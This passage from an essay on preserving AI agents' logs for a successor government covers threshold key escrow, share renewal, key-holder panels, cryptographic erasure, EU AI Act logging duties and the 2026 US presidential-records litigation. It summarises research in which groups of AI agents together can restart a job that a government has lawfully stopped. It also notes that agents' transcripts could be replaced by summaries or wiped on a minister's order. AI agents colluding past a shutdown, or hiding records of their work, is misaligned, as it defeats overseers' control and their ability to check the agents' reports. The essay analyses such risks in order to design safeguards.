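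*Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026) describes a design that lets financial regulators read encrypted transactions, and tests it with five regulators, any three of whom could decrypt together. It reports that over 30 trials, distributing the keys took about half a second on average and a joint decryption took less than a fifth of a second. The design also logs the time of each decryption and which regulators took part. Computing time is no obstacle, though getting several institutions to agree would take days or weeks.

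### How many holders to require

A low threshold makes it easier for a hostile leadership to open the records, while a high one makes it more likely that nobody can. Suppose that holders fail independently, and that a hostile leadership has a 0.2 probability of capturing each one by bribing, threatening or replacing them. Suppose also that each holder has a 0.3 probability of being unavailable to an honest successor, either because they have been captured and refuse to help or because they have died or lost their share.

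In a 2-of-5 scheme, the chance that no holder is captured is 0.8⁵, or 32.8 per cent. The chance that exactly one is captured is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41.0 per cent. In the remaining 26.3 per cent of cases, the hostile leadership has captured at least two holders and can open everything. The same method gives the other figures.

| Holders needed | Chance of wrongful opening | Chance of permanent lock-out |
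|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 65.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 26.3% | 3.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 16.3% |
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 12.6% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.5% | 35.3% |

Going from 2-of-5 to 3-of-5 makes wrongful opening much less likely but lock-outs more likely. Going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7 improves both figures, and a 5-of-9 scheme would improve them again, to 2.0 and 9.9 per cent. These probabilities are invented, and in practice it is hard to find nine independent holders. The best threshold also depends on which failure would do more harm. Where a leak could get people killed, 5-of-7 may be worth its high risk of lock-out.

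In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main scholarly body for cryptographers, could not count the votes in its own election because a trustee had lost his part of the decryption key. The voting system, Helios, had split the key among three trustees and needed all three parts. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement that Gutmann (2025) reposted to a mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than being locked out. The association voided the election and announced a new vote in which two of three trustees would be enough to decrypt the votes, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025).

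The trustee, Moti Yung, is a distinguished cryptographer who has published on protecting split keys, so evidently even experts can lose one. The association could vote again, but a successor locked out of the ministry's log cannot repeat the events it recorded.

### Renewing the shares

When a deposit lasts for decades, thieves have time to collect its key shares one by one. A government that stole one share a year could open a 3-of-5 scheme after three years. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg et al., 1995) describes how to renew the shares periodically without changing the key, so that a thief has to collect enough of them within one period.

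In the toy example, the holders jointly produce a second set of numbers from 20x + 5x², which has no constant term and so doesn't change the key. Each holder adds their new number to their old share and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The shares change from 55, 74, 2, 33 and 70 to 80, 37, 10, 96 and 4. Holders 1, 2 and 3 now compute 3 × 80 − 3 × 37 + 10 = 139, which leaves a remainder of 42, still the correct key. A thief who combined holder 1's old share with the new shares of holders 2 and 3 would get 64, which is not the key.

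The holders can replace a member in much the same way, without re-encrypting the records. They compute a share for the newcomer and then renew all the shares, so the departed member's share no longer works with the others. But three former holders who kept their shares from the same period could still combine them to recover the key. Renewal also doesn't protect against a captured holder who stays in office, because that holder receives a new share too.

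### The candidates

An operator could give shares to many kinds of people and institutions, and all of them have drawbacks.

| Candidate | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | It knows the records and needs them for its daily work | It has the most to hide, and its leaders change at the handover |
| The model provider | It has technical staff, and a change of government doesn't remove it | It wants to keep the customer, and its own model may be to blame |
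| The national archive | Preserving records is its legal duty | Ministers can ignore it, as in South Africa, or dismiss its head, as in Guatemala |
| The courts | Judges can weigh privacy against an investigation and usually have to give reasons | A government may replace the judges, and cases can take years |
| The legislature, including the opposition | Rival parties have a motive to watch each other | Politicians leak, and a landslide may leave hardly any opposition |
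| An outside evaluator working inside the operator | It can read agent logs and may notice what is missing | It depends on the operator for access and perhaps for money |
| A foreign or international body | The home government cannot dismiss it or search its offices | It has interests of its own and may take sides |
| The people affected | They have the strongest interest in their own records | They are scattered, may lose their keys, and may include real criminals |

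The operator can keep a key to its working copy, but opening the deposited copy should never require the operator's consent. This also applies to an AI company that uses its own model internally, the situation Stix and colleagues examine. The provider and the operator are the same company in that case, so giving the provider a share of the key would add no independence.

If one seat is reserved for the opposition, the old governing party may claim it once the rival party takes office. In a 4-of-7 scheme this does little harm, since one holder alone can neither open files nor block their opening. It may even be useful, because the former ministers' party can then check that the new government isn't opening files in secret.

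The 400 account holders would make a poor panel, but each could have a key to their own file. The recorder would encrypt two copies of each record key, one for the panel and one for the person concerned, so that person could read the file even if the panel refused. In a genuine money-laundering case, the ministry would want to delay this access. A court should limit the delay, since an official with something to hide would want to extend it indefinitely.

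### The fewest people who could control the panel

A panel of respectable institutions may still answer to very few people. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, offer a way to find out how few. Their model has five AI agents with narrow permissions running a government's computing infrastructure. From the normal starting state, no agent alone can restart a job that the government has lawfully stopped, but 10 of the 31 possible groups can, which an auditor who reviewed the agents one at a time would miss.

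Sahoo and Shenk list the smallest groups of agents that succeed. One consists of a scheduler and a restart controller, and the other of a planning agent, a cyber-defence agent and the same restart controller. They then look for the smallest set that includes at least one member of every group, called a hitting set. Here it is the restart controller alone, so removing its permission to restart jobs blocks both groups. They worked this out by hand and tested no real agents, but the counting method applies equally well to key holders.

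For a panel, the list should contain the groups that can open the records. Any set of holders that includes at least one member of each group, called a hitting set, can block every opening by refusing together. In a plain threshold scheme, where any *t* of *n* holders can open the records, the smallest blocking group has *n* − *t* + 1 members. Blocking therefore takes four holders in a 4-of-7 scheme and three in a 5-of-7 scheme. In the cryptographers' election, any one trustee could block.

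The count then has to be repeated for whoever can dismiss, pay or command the holders. Sahoo and Shenk do something similar when they group agents by shared origin. The scheduler and the restart controller belong to one group, so a failure that seems to need two agents needs only one common source. Here is a plausible panel for the ministry's log, in a country where the president's party controls parliament:

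| Key holder | Who can dismiss, pay or command it |
|---|---|
| Supreme court | The president, who appoints its head |
| National archive | The president |
| Parliament's audit office | The president, through the governing majority |
| Outside evaluator | The president, through the ministry that pays it |
| Opposition's nominee | The opposition parties |
| Bar association, for the account holders | Its members |
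| Archive abroad | The host country's government |

A hostile leadership needs four key holders on its side, and the president already controls four seats, so the president can open or block everything alone. If a foundation paid the evaluator instead, the president would control only three seats and would need one more. Raising the threshold to five would then be a mistake, because three seats would be enough to block every opening. It would be better to change how the key holders are chosen, for instance by letting the judges elect the court's key holder and requiring a two-thirds vote in parliament for the head of the archive.

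Shared control also invalidates the earlier calculations. Suppose one minister appointed three of the holders in a 3-of-5 scheme, and a hostile leadership captures either all three or none of them. Each holder's own risks stay at 0.2 and 0.3, but the chance of wrongful opening rises from 5.8 to 20 per cent, because one successful capture is now enough. The chance of lock-out rises from 16.3 to 23.9 per cent. If one person appointed all seven holders in a 4-of-7 scheme, the chance of wrongful opening would be 20 per cent, the same as with a single holder, and the chance of lock-out would be 20.5 per cent.

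### How the internet guards its root key

The best-documented panel of key holders protects the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Software can check that an answer is genuine by following a chain of signatures back to a single root key. IANA manages the system's top level, called the root zone, and is part of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names.

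IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the private key to stay inside special hardware that operates only if three of seven outside officers are present. Seven other people hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and five of them must come together to restore it. None may be affiliated with ICANN, with its subsidiary that runs the system, or with Verisign, which maintains the root zone. The smart cards that activate the hardware all have the same PIN, 11223344, which is printed in the public policy, so the protection comes from the locked boxes and the people watching.

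The holders are volunteers with fairly demanding duties. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, an officer travels to one or two ceremonies a year with the key to a safe-deposit box containing the credentials. Holders of backup shares prove every year that they still have their cards, and test them on site every five years. All holders must be ready to travel to an emergency ceremony within 48 to 72 hours, with an American visa if they need one. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists each holder's name, country and term. There are currently 21 holders from 17 countries: seven officers for each of the two sites and seven holders of backup shares. There are also 12 vetted substitutes. IANA also publishes the scripts, logs and photographs of the ceremonies (*DNSSEC Information*).

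A panel for agent logs could copy most of this, especially the yearly check, which might have revealed a lost key before the cryptographers voted. But while the root-zone holders make secret use of the key difficult, they cannot stop the operator from using it openly. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the safe-deposit boxes, on film, if the officers cannot come and the current signatures are about to expire. If the backup holders are unavailable, staff can create a temporary new key.

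Letting the operator drill the boxes in an emergency is sensible for a signing key, because a new one can replace it, but a lost decryption key has no replacement. If the panel for the ministry's log allowed emergency drilling, a hostile leadership would soon declare an emergency to get access to the key.

The root zone also shows how key holders can all become unavailable at once. ICANN says the COVID-19 pandemic forced remote-only attendance at the ceremonies for a time. The holders could not travel in 2020, and face-to-face ceremonies resumed only in 2022, according to a timeline from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group. Both root-zone sites are in the United States, so closing its borders to foreign key holders would have a similar effect.

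One organisation, ICANN, also appoints all the holders. *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (NicNames, 2025) reports that it appointed eight new ones in November 2025. When the US government was planning the system in 2008, it considered dividing the root key itself among several separate operators, a design that *Proposed Process Flow No. 6* describes. An agent log that has to survive a fight over control of the state would be closer to that rejected design, because no single organisation should be able to choose the whole panel.

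### The case against key escrow

Many security researchers would object to the whole idea. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls, with two agencies each holding half of every chip's key. Both agencies, NIST and part of the Treasury, answered to the president, so one person had authority over the holders of both halves. In 1997 eleven prominent cryptographers and security experts published a detailed case against such systems, and they repeated it in 2015 with several new colleagues.

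Critics of key escrow have argued that a store of keys is a tempting target, since one successful break-in exposes everything the keys protect. The extra machinery also creates new flaws. Good modern systems erase keys soon after use so that a thief cannot read old messages, whereas escrow requires somebody to keep the keys. And once one government has access, others will demand it. A scandal in Greece supports the general concern, although it did not involve escrowed keys. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping function built into Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister.

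The ministry's log belongs to the ministry. A log of freeze orders describes what officials did with public power, so a minister has no right to keep it from a lawful successor. Giving the successor access makes nobody's telephone less secure, whereas the Clipper chip would have opened private conversations between citizens. The critics of 1997 themselves accepted that organisations often need to recover their own stored data, and they contrasted this need with governments' demand for access to communications.

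That answers the objection about rights, but only part of the technical one. The log still contains financial details of 400 people who never agreed to the deposit, and the panel's key would still be worth stealing. Escrow therefore seems justified for records of consequential official acts, with the key shares kept offline and an end date for each record. It would be much harder to justify for an agent that reads citizens' letters or chats with them about their health, because most of that log is about the citizens.

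### Two claimants to one government

After a disputed election, the president and the challenger might each send the key holders a properly signed request for the log. Conflicting authenticated orders are among the legal questions Sahoo and Shenk leave open, and they warn that technical systems may settle such questions in practice if they stay unresolved.

If opening the records requires more than half of the key holders, the rival claimants cannot each open them through their own loyal holders. As with the witnesses' signatures, any two groups large enough to meet the threshold must share at least one member. In a 2-of-5 scheme, two separate pairs of loyal holders could each open the records for a different claimant.

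A foreign holder will probably follow its own government's view of who is in power. In 2019 Nicolás Maduro and Juan Guaidó both claimed to be president of Venezuela, and rival boards of the country's central bank later went to court in London over more than a billion dollars' worth of gold at the Bank of England. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that British courts had to accept the British government's recognition of Guaidó, who did not control the ministries in Caracas. A similar ruling on a ministry's log could give the files to a claimant who could not question any of the ministry's officials.

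It is better if key holders never have to decide who governs. Their terms could recognize a successor once two of three events certified by other bodies have occurred, such as the electoral commission's result, the supreme court's confirmation and the new parliament's first vote. Until then, the holders would keep every copy, suspend all deletion and refuse broad requests. They could still open a single file for a judge or for the person whose account it concerns. Waiting would delay an honest successor but would not damage the encrypted entries.

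These rules can fail too. A usurper who stays in power for ten years may gain control of the electoral commission, the court and the parliament, and most foreign governments will eventually deal with whoever is in power. Setting a date after which the panel may open the log only for an independent inquiry would limit what such a ruler gains by waiting.

### What a vengeful successor could do

Even an undisputed successor may want the files for revenge. The ministry's log could show which banks an opposition party used, which junior official clicked "approve" and which one objected. In 2005 the Polish journalist Bronisław Wildstein copied an index of names from the archive of the communist-era secret police, and it soon spread online. The index mixed officers and informants with people the police had only considered recruiting, which put many innocent people under suspicion.

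Separate keys reduce the damage. The panel could open the file on account 117 without opening the other 399, and the recorder could lock officials' names under a different key with a higher threshold. An investigator would first see that "official 12" had approved the freeze, and would have to give reasons for wanting the name. The accused should also be able to ask for entries to be opened. Otherwise the new government could open only those that hurt their defense and leave the ones that help it locked.

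A public log can also prevent anyone from opening records secretly, as long as the key holders follow the rules. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) analyses a method called transparent decryption. Each key holder runs a simple program that uses the holder's share of the key only after checking that the log contains the request and that nobody has changed earlier entries. People can check the log to see whether anyone has opened their records. If they are denied access to the log, they should assume that someone has. Cheval and colleagues used an automated prover to verify that no one can learn the encrypted content without leaving a request in the log.

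That proof assumes honest key holders, and in a 4-of-7 scheme, four captured holders could still decrypt files in secret. Publicity also doesn't restrain a government that doesn't mind being seen. Sahoo and Shenk warn that such safeguards strengthen whoever holds them, so in a state where one faction dominates every institution, they could make the apparatus more obedient to that faction. No technique can undo the disclosure after the panel has opened a file and someone has read it.

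In extreme cases it may be right to make the records permanently unreadable. In March 1943 members of the Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's population registry because the German occupiers were using it to find Jews and people in hiding, but the fire destroyed only part of it. Four of the seven key holders could make all the records unreadable by destroying their shares, since the other three could not open them. However, an outgoing minister with four friends on the panel could arrange the same thing. The terms should therefore require any holder who destroys a share to announce it at once, while the others may still have time to renew their shares and replace the lost one.

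## Laws on keeping and deleting records, and officials who reject them

Unless a law backs them, the key holders' terms are a private agreement that a new government can cancel. The laws that cover AI logs require much less than a successor would need. In the United States, the White House has argued since April 2026 that the law protecting its records is invalid.

### The EU's six-month minimum

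Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help the police judge evidence. Developers must build these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system performs in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result.

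Article 19 requires the system's developer to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the "deployer", the Act's word for the operator. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The developer must keep the technical documentation for ten years. A successor might therefore find a full description of how a system worked after the logs of what it did have been deleted. None of the three articles requires anyone to seal the log or give an outsider a copy.

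If a government deletes its logs as soon as the six-month minimum allows, its successor gets only the last eighth of the record from a four-year term, or the last tenth from a five-year term. In the invented case, the agents froze the 400 accounts six months before the new ministers arrived, so the old ministry could lawfully have deleted the log on the day of the handover.

The ministry's agents might not count as high-risk. According to the Act's introductory text, systems that financial intelligence units use for administrative analysis under money-laundering law should not be classed as high-risk law-enforcement systems. The ministry would probably argue that its agents do this kind of analysis. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

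High-risk systems don't have to comply yet either. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties to December 2027 for systems listed by their use, such as policing and recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. A government that leaves office before these dates will have had no duty under these articles to keep logs.

European and international standards bodies are also still drafting the technical standards for logging, which are meant to turn Article 12's general aims into specific requirements. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The drafters may therefore decide whether a log must name the person who gave an instruction, which the Act leaves open for most systems.

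### What US agencies have to keep

The US Federal Records Act covers recorded information in any form that documents an agency's business. An AI agent's instructions, outputs and logs can therefore be federal records without any special rule for AI. An agency may destroy such records only under a schedule approved by the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives.

How long an agency must keep an agent's logs depends on which schedule it applies. It might treat a freeze order as the final record and the agent's lookups and drafts as "intermediary" records, which a general schedule lets it destroy once it has produced the final record and no longer needs them for its work. The order would then survive without the evidence behind it. Another general schedule lets agencies destroy cybersecurity event logs after 30 months, which is longer than the EU's minimum but shorter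 than a president's term. An agency could avoid both problems by asking the Archivist to approve a separate schedule for agents' logs, with a period longer than four years.

### Who owns a president's papers

The Federal Records Act has never applied to the president's own records. Until the 1970s, presidents owned their papers and took them home. After Richard Nixon resigned in 1974, he agreed with a federal official to send more than 40 million pages and the secret Oval Office tapes to California. The agreement allowed the tapes to be destroyed eventually, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026). Congress quickly passed a law to take the material back, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1977.

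The Presidential Records Act of 1978 made the records of later presidents public property from the start. Presidents must document their official work and preserve the records, but they alone control those records while in office. The public can usually request access five years after a president leaves office, though the president can extend the wait to twelve years for some categories.

The Act also lets a sitting president destroy records that no longer have value, after getting the Archivist's written views. If the Archivist thinks Congress may be interested, the Archivist must notify Congress, and the president must then wait at least 60 days. After that the president may go ahead, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026) explains. To stop the destruction, Congress would normally have to pass a new law within those 60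 days, and the president could veto it. The Archivist is a weak check too, because the president can dismiss the Archivist, as Donald Trump did in February 2025.

### The opinion of 1 April

On 1 April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the whole Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and concluded that the president "need not further comply with its dictates". The executive branch customarily treats the office's opinions as binding.

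The office argued in its opinion that Congress can pass laws only under powers the Constitution gives it, and that none of those powers covers the president's papers. Congress may investigate, but only to serve a valid legislative need, and the office saw none here. Congress may also pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out the government's powers, but the office held that this law restricts the president instead of helping. It also said that Congress had left presidents' papers alone for most of the country's history. It considered the 1977 ruling both wrong and limited to an emergency law about one president's records.

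Critics replied that the opinion had overlooked the most relevant part of the Constitution, the Property Clause, which lets Congress make rules about property belonging to the United States. In *A New Low?* (2026), Jonathan Shaub, who once worked in the office, points out that the 52-page opinion never mentions the clause, although the Justice Department had relied mainly on it to defend the earlier law in the 1970s. Shaub accepts that the clause does not settle the matter by itself, because someone still has to decide whether the papers are federal property.

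Whether the government must pay for a president's papers depends on who owns them. Nixon owned his when Congress took them, so the government had to compensate him and eventually paid his estate $18 million. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 avoids this problem by declaring the papers public property before they are written, so a president who takes office under it never owns them.

The second dispute is over whether Congress can pass laws that burden the executive. Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* argues that if it could not, a huge range of other laws would be invalid too. The article also objects to the office's narrow reading of the 1977 ruling, arguing that Congress would often act too late if it had to wait for evidence that a president was destroying records.

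The administration argues that advisers will speak less freely if they expect the public to read their words, and that keeping so many records is a burden. It has some support from Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who served under George W. Bush. He told NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) that Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" preservation law, but he objected to the Act's rules on access for Congress and public disclosure. The Congressional Research Service notes, however, that the Act gives Congress no right to a sitting president's records. The Act also has a clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part, so the duty to preserve records, which matters most to a successor, could survive even if the access rules were invalid.

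### Keeping the summary and deleting the original

On 2 April the White House counsel, David Warrington, issued guidance telling staff to preserve paper and electronic records and not to delete e-mails. But they had to keep a text message only if it was the sole record of a decision or contained unique information, and the guidance encouraged them to copy any such information into an e-mail or memo.

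Judge John Bates, a Bush appointee, noted that almost no text messages would survive under these two rules together, because once a staff member has summarised a message in a memo, it is no longer unique and can be deleted. The White House's technology director said that its systems archive texts from work phones, but this did not cover personal phones.

An operator could write the same rule for AI agents, requiring each agent to write a one-page summary of its work, then keeping the summary and deleting the transcript as a duplicate. Nobody could then check the summary against what the agent had done.

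Bates also found nothing in the guidance about records that the president or vice president creates, or about the procedure for disposing of records. At a hearing, the government's lawyer could not say that the president would notify the Archivist before destroying any records.

### The injunction and the appeal

The American Historical Association and American Oversight sued on 6 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump White House Hit With Suit Over Preserving Official Records* (2026). The Freedom of the Press Foundation and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington brought a second case. On 20 May Bates granted preliminary injunctions, temporary orders that apply while a case continues.

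The order from Bates (2026), in *Freedom of the Press Foundation v. Trump*, took effect on 26 May. It requires the White House offices it names and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to comply fully with the Act. Staff may use Signal, WhatsApp or other unofficial accounts for official records only if they copy each message to an official account or forward it there within 20 days. The White House also had to send the order to every covered employee and report to the court on what it had done.

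The order does not name Trump or Vice President JD Vance, because courts generally cannot order a president to perform official duties. It does cover their aides, including Stephen Miller, then deputy chief of staff, as well as the National Security Council, according to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*. Aides must preserve any note the president sends them, but the order cannot protect a note he tears up without showing anyone.

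Bates found that the Act is probably constitutional and that there was a substantial risk of the White House no longer fully complying with it. He did not find that anyone had destroyed a record, but he acted on the risk because a later judgment could not restore deleted messages.

The government appealed. The district court paused the rest of the case but left the injunction in force, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump*. In August, 106 Members of Congress (2026) filed a brief supporting the injunction. In the latest reported step, on 16 October, three appeals judges sharply questioned the government's lawyer about where the president's power over official papers would end, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. Hallas (2026), in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*,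 also wrote that the judges strongly challenged the claim of private ownership. Tough questions don't always predict a ruling, and Edney thinks the administration wants to take the case to the Supreme Court.

### The November allegations

The next dispute concerned the Interior Department, which manages national parks and other federal land. The Federal Records Act governs its files, so neither the April opinion nor Bates's injunction covers them directly. In August, after the first reports of shredding at the department, Democrats in Congress asked whether it was breaking records laws and whether its inspector general, the internal watchdog, could be trusted to investigate (Stevenson, 2026, *Democrats warn Interior not to shred official documents*).

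In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won control of the House of Representatives from January. A week later, Serfaty and Grayer (2026), in *Whistleblowers tell Democrats documents linked to Trump's construction projects are being destroyed*, reported insiders' warnings that Interior Department records were being destroyed. The records concerned projects including a golf course, an arch and a White House ballroom. Henderson (2026), in *Interior Department Records on Trump DC Projects Destroyed?*, reported that the department called the claims "100% false". Thompson (2026), in *Trump Minions Launch Desperate Cover-Up Before Dems Get Power*, also reported that government representatives denied the allegations.

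Unnamed insiders have made an accusation, which the department's political opponents relayed and the department flatly denies. So far the public has no proof either way. A complete list of the files from before the election, held by someone outside the department, could settle much of the argument.

Jared Huffman, a senior House Democrat, told agencies to preserve every record of the projects and sent the same demand to Lockheed Martin and John Deere. Writing to the companies was sensible because the department cannot destroy any copies of letters and contracts they may have.

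On 18 November Robert Garcia, who is due to chair the House's main oversight committee, sent more preservation letters. The recipients included two of the president's sons, his son-in-law Jared Kushner, Vance, and Miller, who had since become chief of staff. The House Oversight Committee Democrats reported 12 letters in *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Launches Document Preservation Letters* (2026), while Sprunt counted 13 recipients in *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (2026).

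Garcia cannot issue subpoenas until his party controls the committee, but anyone who deletes a file after receiving one of these letters will find it hard to claim that nobody warned them. A letter would be much less useful if an automatic schedule deleted the files because nobody remembered to switch it off.

### What penalties can deter

Under American law, an official who wilfully and unlawfully destroys a federal record can go to prison for up to three years, and a custodian who does so can lose their office. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The Presidential Records Act has no criminal penalty.

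Finding someone to enforce these laws is difficult. If an agency head does not act on unlawfully removed records, the Archivist can ask the Attorney General to sue or notify Congress. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia observed that the Presidential Records Act does not give the Archivist even that power. The Attorney General answers to the president, who can also pardon people for federal crimes before they are charged.

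A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that somebody notices a destroyed log, a 0.1 probability that a prosecutor who answers to the destroyers then brings a case, and a 0.5 probability of conviction. With a three-year sentence, the expected punishment is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 36 months = 0.9 months.

A sealed and witnessed log might make it certain that somebody notices, but this would raise the expected sentence only from 0.9 to 1.8 months. Replacing the prosecutor with an independent one who brings a case eight times out of ten would, on its own, raise it to 7.2 months. Doing both would raise it to 14.4 months. These numbers are invented, but because the probabilities multiply, one very low probability can cancel out a severe sentence. Even with both changes, an official might prefer to destroy a log that would prove a crime carrying ten years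 in prison.

Penalties probably work better on subordinates than on ministers, because the administrator who types the command cannot count on a pardon, as a minister might. The usual limit for prosecuting federal crimes is five years, so an official can still be prosecuted for something done on the first day of a four-year term for a year after the term ends. Sending Bates's order to every covered employee should have a similar effect, because anyone who knowingly defies it risks being held in contempt of court. This protection weakens if a minister can tell an AI agent, rather than a subordinate, to wipe the log.

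The EU's penalties have a similar weakness. Companies that breach the logging duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, but each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, and by how much. Even where fines are allowed, a fine on the ministry would only move money from one part of the state to another.

### How to delete from a log that only grows

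Some records should be deleted. EU data protection law forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and lets people ask for it to be erased. If the ministry's agents investigated 400 account holders and found nothing against 300, those 300 have good reason to want their files deleted.

An append-only log makes this difficult, because removing an entry breaks the chain of hashes. Leaving only the hash of a person's details may not be enough either, because such details are often easy to guess. A common solution is cryptographic erasure, which makes encrypted records unreadable by destroying their keys. For the freeze of account 117, it could work like this, with a toy cipher:

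1. The recorder creates a random key for this entry alone, here 642.
2. It encrypts the account number by adding the key and keeping the last three digits. 117 + 642 gives 759.
3. It puts the hash of 759 in the log and sends 759 to everyone who holds a copy of the records.
4. It locks the key so that only the panel of key holders can unlock it, and sends the locked key to two or three separate key stores. It then erases its own copy.
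5. When the time comes to delete the entry, the key stores destroy the locked key, including any backups.
6. The recorder adds a new entry to the log stating which key the stores destroyed, when and on what legal ground.

Every copy of 759 is still there and every hash still matches, but 759 could now stand for any account. With a key of 641 it would be account 118, and with a key of 535 it would be account 224. Real ciphers don't leave every possibility equally likely, but nobody knows a practical way to read a well-encrypted entry without its key. The deleted entries could become readable again if someone breaks the cipher decades later.

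Backups of the records must not include the locked keys. Otherwise the panel could use a locked key from any old backup to unlock an entry that was supposed to be deleted. Storing the keys in more places makes accidental loss less likely but complete deletion harder.

Nobody can prove that every copy of a key is gone. A key store can show that it no longer has the key, but an official may have copied it beforehand. A departing minister could have the records officially erased and still read them with a private copy of the key, which might be useful for blackmail.

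Cryptographic erasure also makes a purge easy. If each of the 8,400 entries has a 32-byte key, all the keys together take up about 270 kilobytes. Whoever controls the key stores can delete them in an instant, making the record of the whole operation unreadable in every copy at home and abroad. The hashes would remain intact, so the record may still appear undamaged. The key stores, like the copies, should therefore be under separate control.

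### Proving that only the right entries have gone

Encrypted entries take up space, so the holder of a copy will eventually want to delete them altogether. With Crosby and Wallach's expiry dates, others can check that the deleted entries had expired, because each combined hash also covers the latest expiry date among the entries below it.

In the toy tree of eight entries, suppose that entry 3, the freeze of account 224, expires at the end of 2035 because of a court case. All the others expire at the end of 2030. In January 2031 the holder can delete the following:

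| Part of the tree | Latest expiry date | What the holder can delete | What it has to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 and 2 | 2030 | Both | Their combined hash, 37 |
| Entries 3 and 4 | 2035 | Only entry 4 | Entry 3, and the hash of entry 4, which is 42 |
| Entries 5 to 8 | 2030 | All four | Their combined hash, 81 |

Anyone can still calculate the top hash, 64, from entry 3 and the hashes 42, 37 and 81. The same three hashes proved the presence of account 224 earlier, so the proof is kept with the remaining entry.

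If the holder had also deleted entry 3, it could show only a hash with an expiry date of 2035, and a checker would see that an entry had been deleted too early. If the holder claimed the date was 2030, the top hash would no longer match.

The proof shows that the holder followed the expiry dates, but not that the dates were fair. Officials could set embarrassing entries to expire after six months and routine ones after ten years, and the proof would still be valid after the embarrassing entries were deleted. To prevent this, a public schedule should set the retention period for each kind of entry before the agents start work. Officials should be able to extend the expiry dates of existing entries but never bring them forward.

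Early deletions, such as those that account holders request, need a separate check. An auditor can compare the entries that became unreadable before their expiry date with the deletions in the log. If 30 entries are unreadable and the log records only 29 deletions, somebody has to account for the other entry. This check also helps distinguish a purge from an accident, because a key store's operator who loses a key by mistake should report the loss before anyone asks.

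The stated reason for a deletion can still be false. Officials might forge requests from account holders, so the key stores should confirm each request with the person named. A ministry might also claim that privacy law requires the deletion, much as East Germany's interim government argued in 1989. That argument is often weak, because EU law allows exceptions to deletion for legal duties, public archives and legal claims. People who need their data for a lawsuit can also ask an organisation to keep it without otherwise using it. The 400 account holders could use this right to stop the ministry from erasing the evidence they need, if they know the record exists.

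### Delays and freezes

If deletions are recorded in the log, a successor can see what was deleted, but only when it is too late to object. Advance notice would give people time to object. Suppose the ministry had to announce every early deletion 90 days in advance, giving the entry's number and the legal ground but no personal details. With a two-week handover, no deletion that officials requested after the election, or up to 76 days before it, could take effect before the new ministers arrived.

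The 60-day wait in the Presidential Records Act is too short to protect records until power changes hands. If the White House had started the wait on election day, 3 November 2026, it would have ended on 2 January, the day before the new House's term begins. A presidential handover takes about eleven weeks, so a president could start the wait more than two weeks after losing an election and still destroy the records before leaving office. A delay should be longer than the longest normal handover.

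A long delay can conflict with a person's right to erasure, since EU law usually gives organisations one month to act on a request, or up to three in complicated cases. One compromise is to lock the entry at once so the ministry's staff cannot read it, and destroy the key later. Regulators might not accept this in every case, so a law should explicitly allow it.

The law should also require consent from outside the ministry, for example from four of the seven key holders, before anyone deletes an entry early. Other entries should expire automatically under the public schedule, because people asked to approve thousands of routine deletions would get tired and approve them without reading them.

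All deletion, even routine deletion, should stop during a change of leadership. South Africa's bans on destruction came only after most of the damage was done, so a freeze has to start automatically. It could start six months before a scheduled election. It should start immediately after the dissolution of parliament, a vote of no confidence or the removal of a head of government. The freeze should also cancel every pending deletion, so that the 90-day delay protects records even when nobody foresaw the crisis.

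The dispute over the Interior Department suggests that the freeze should also start when control of parliament or of an investigating committee is about to change. In November 2026, the president's party lost control of the body that can investigate the department while still holding the White House. A freeze that applied only when the government changed would miss such a case.

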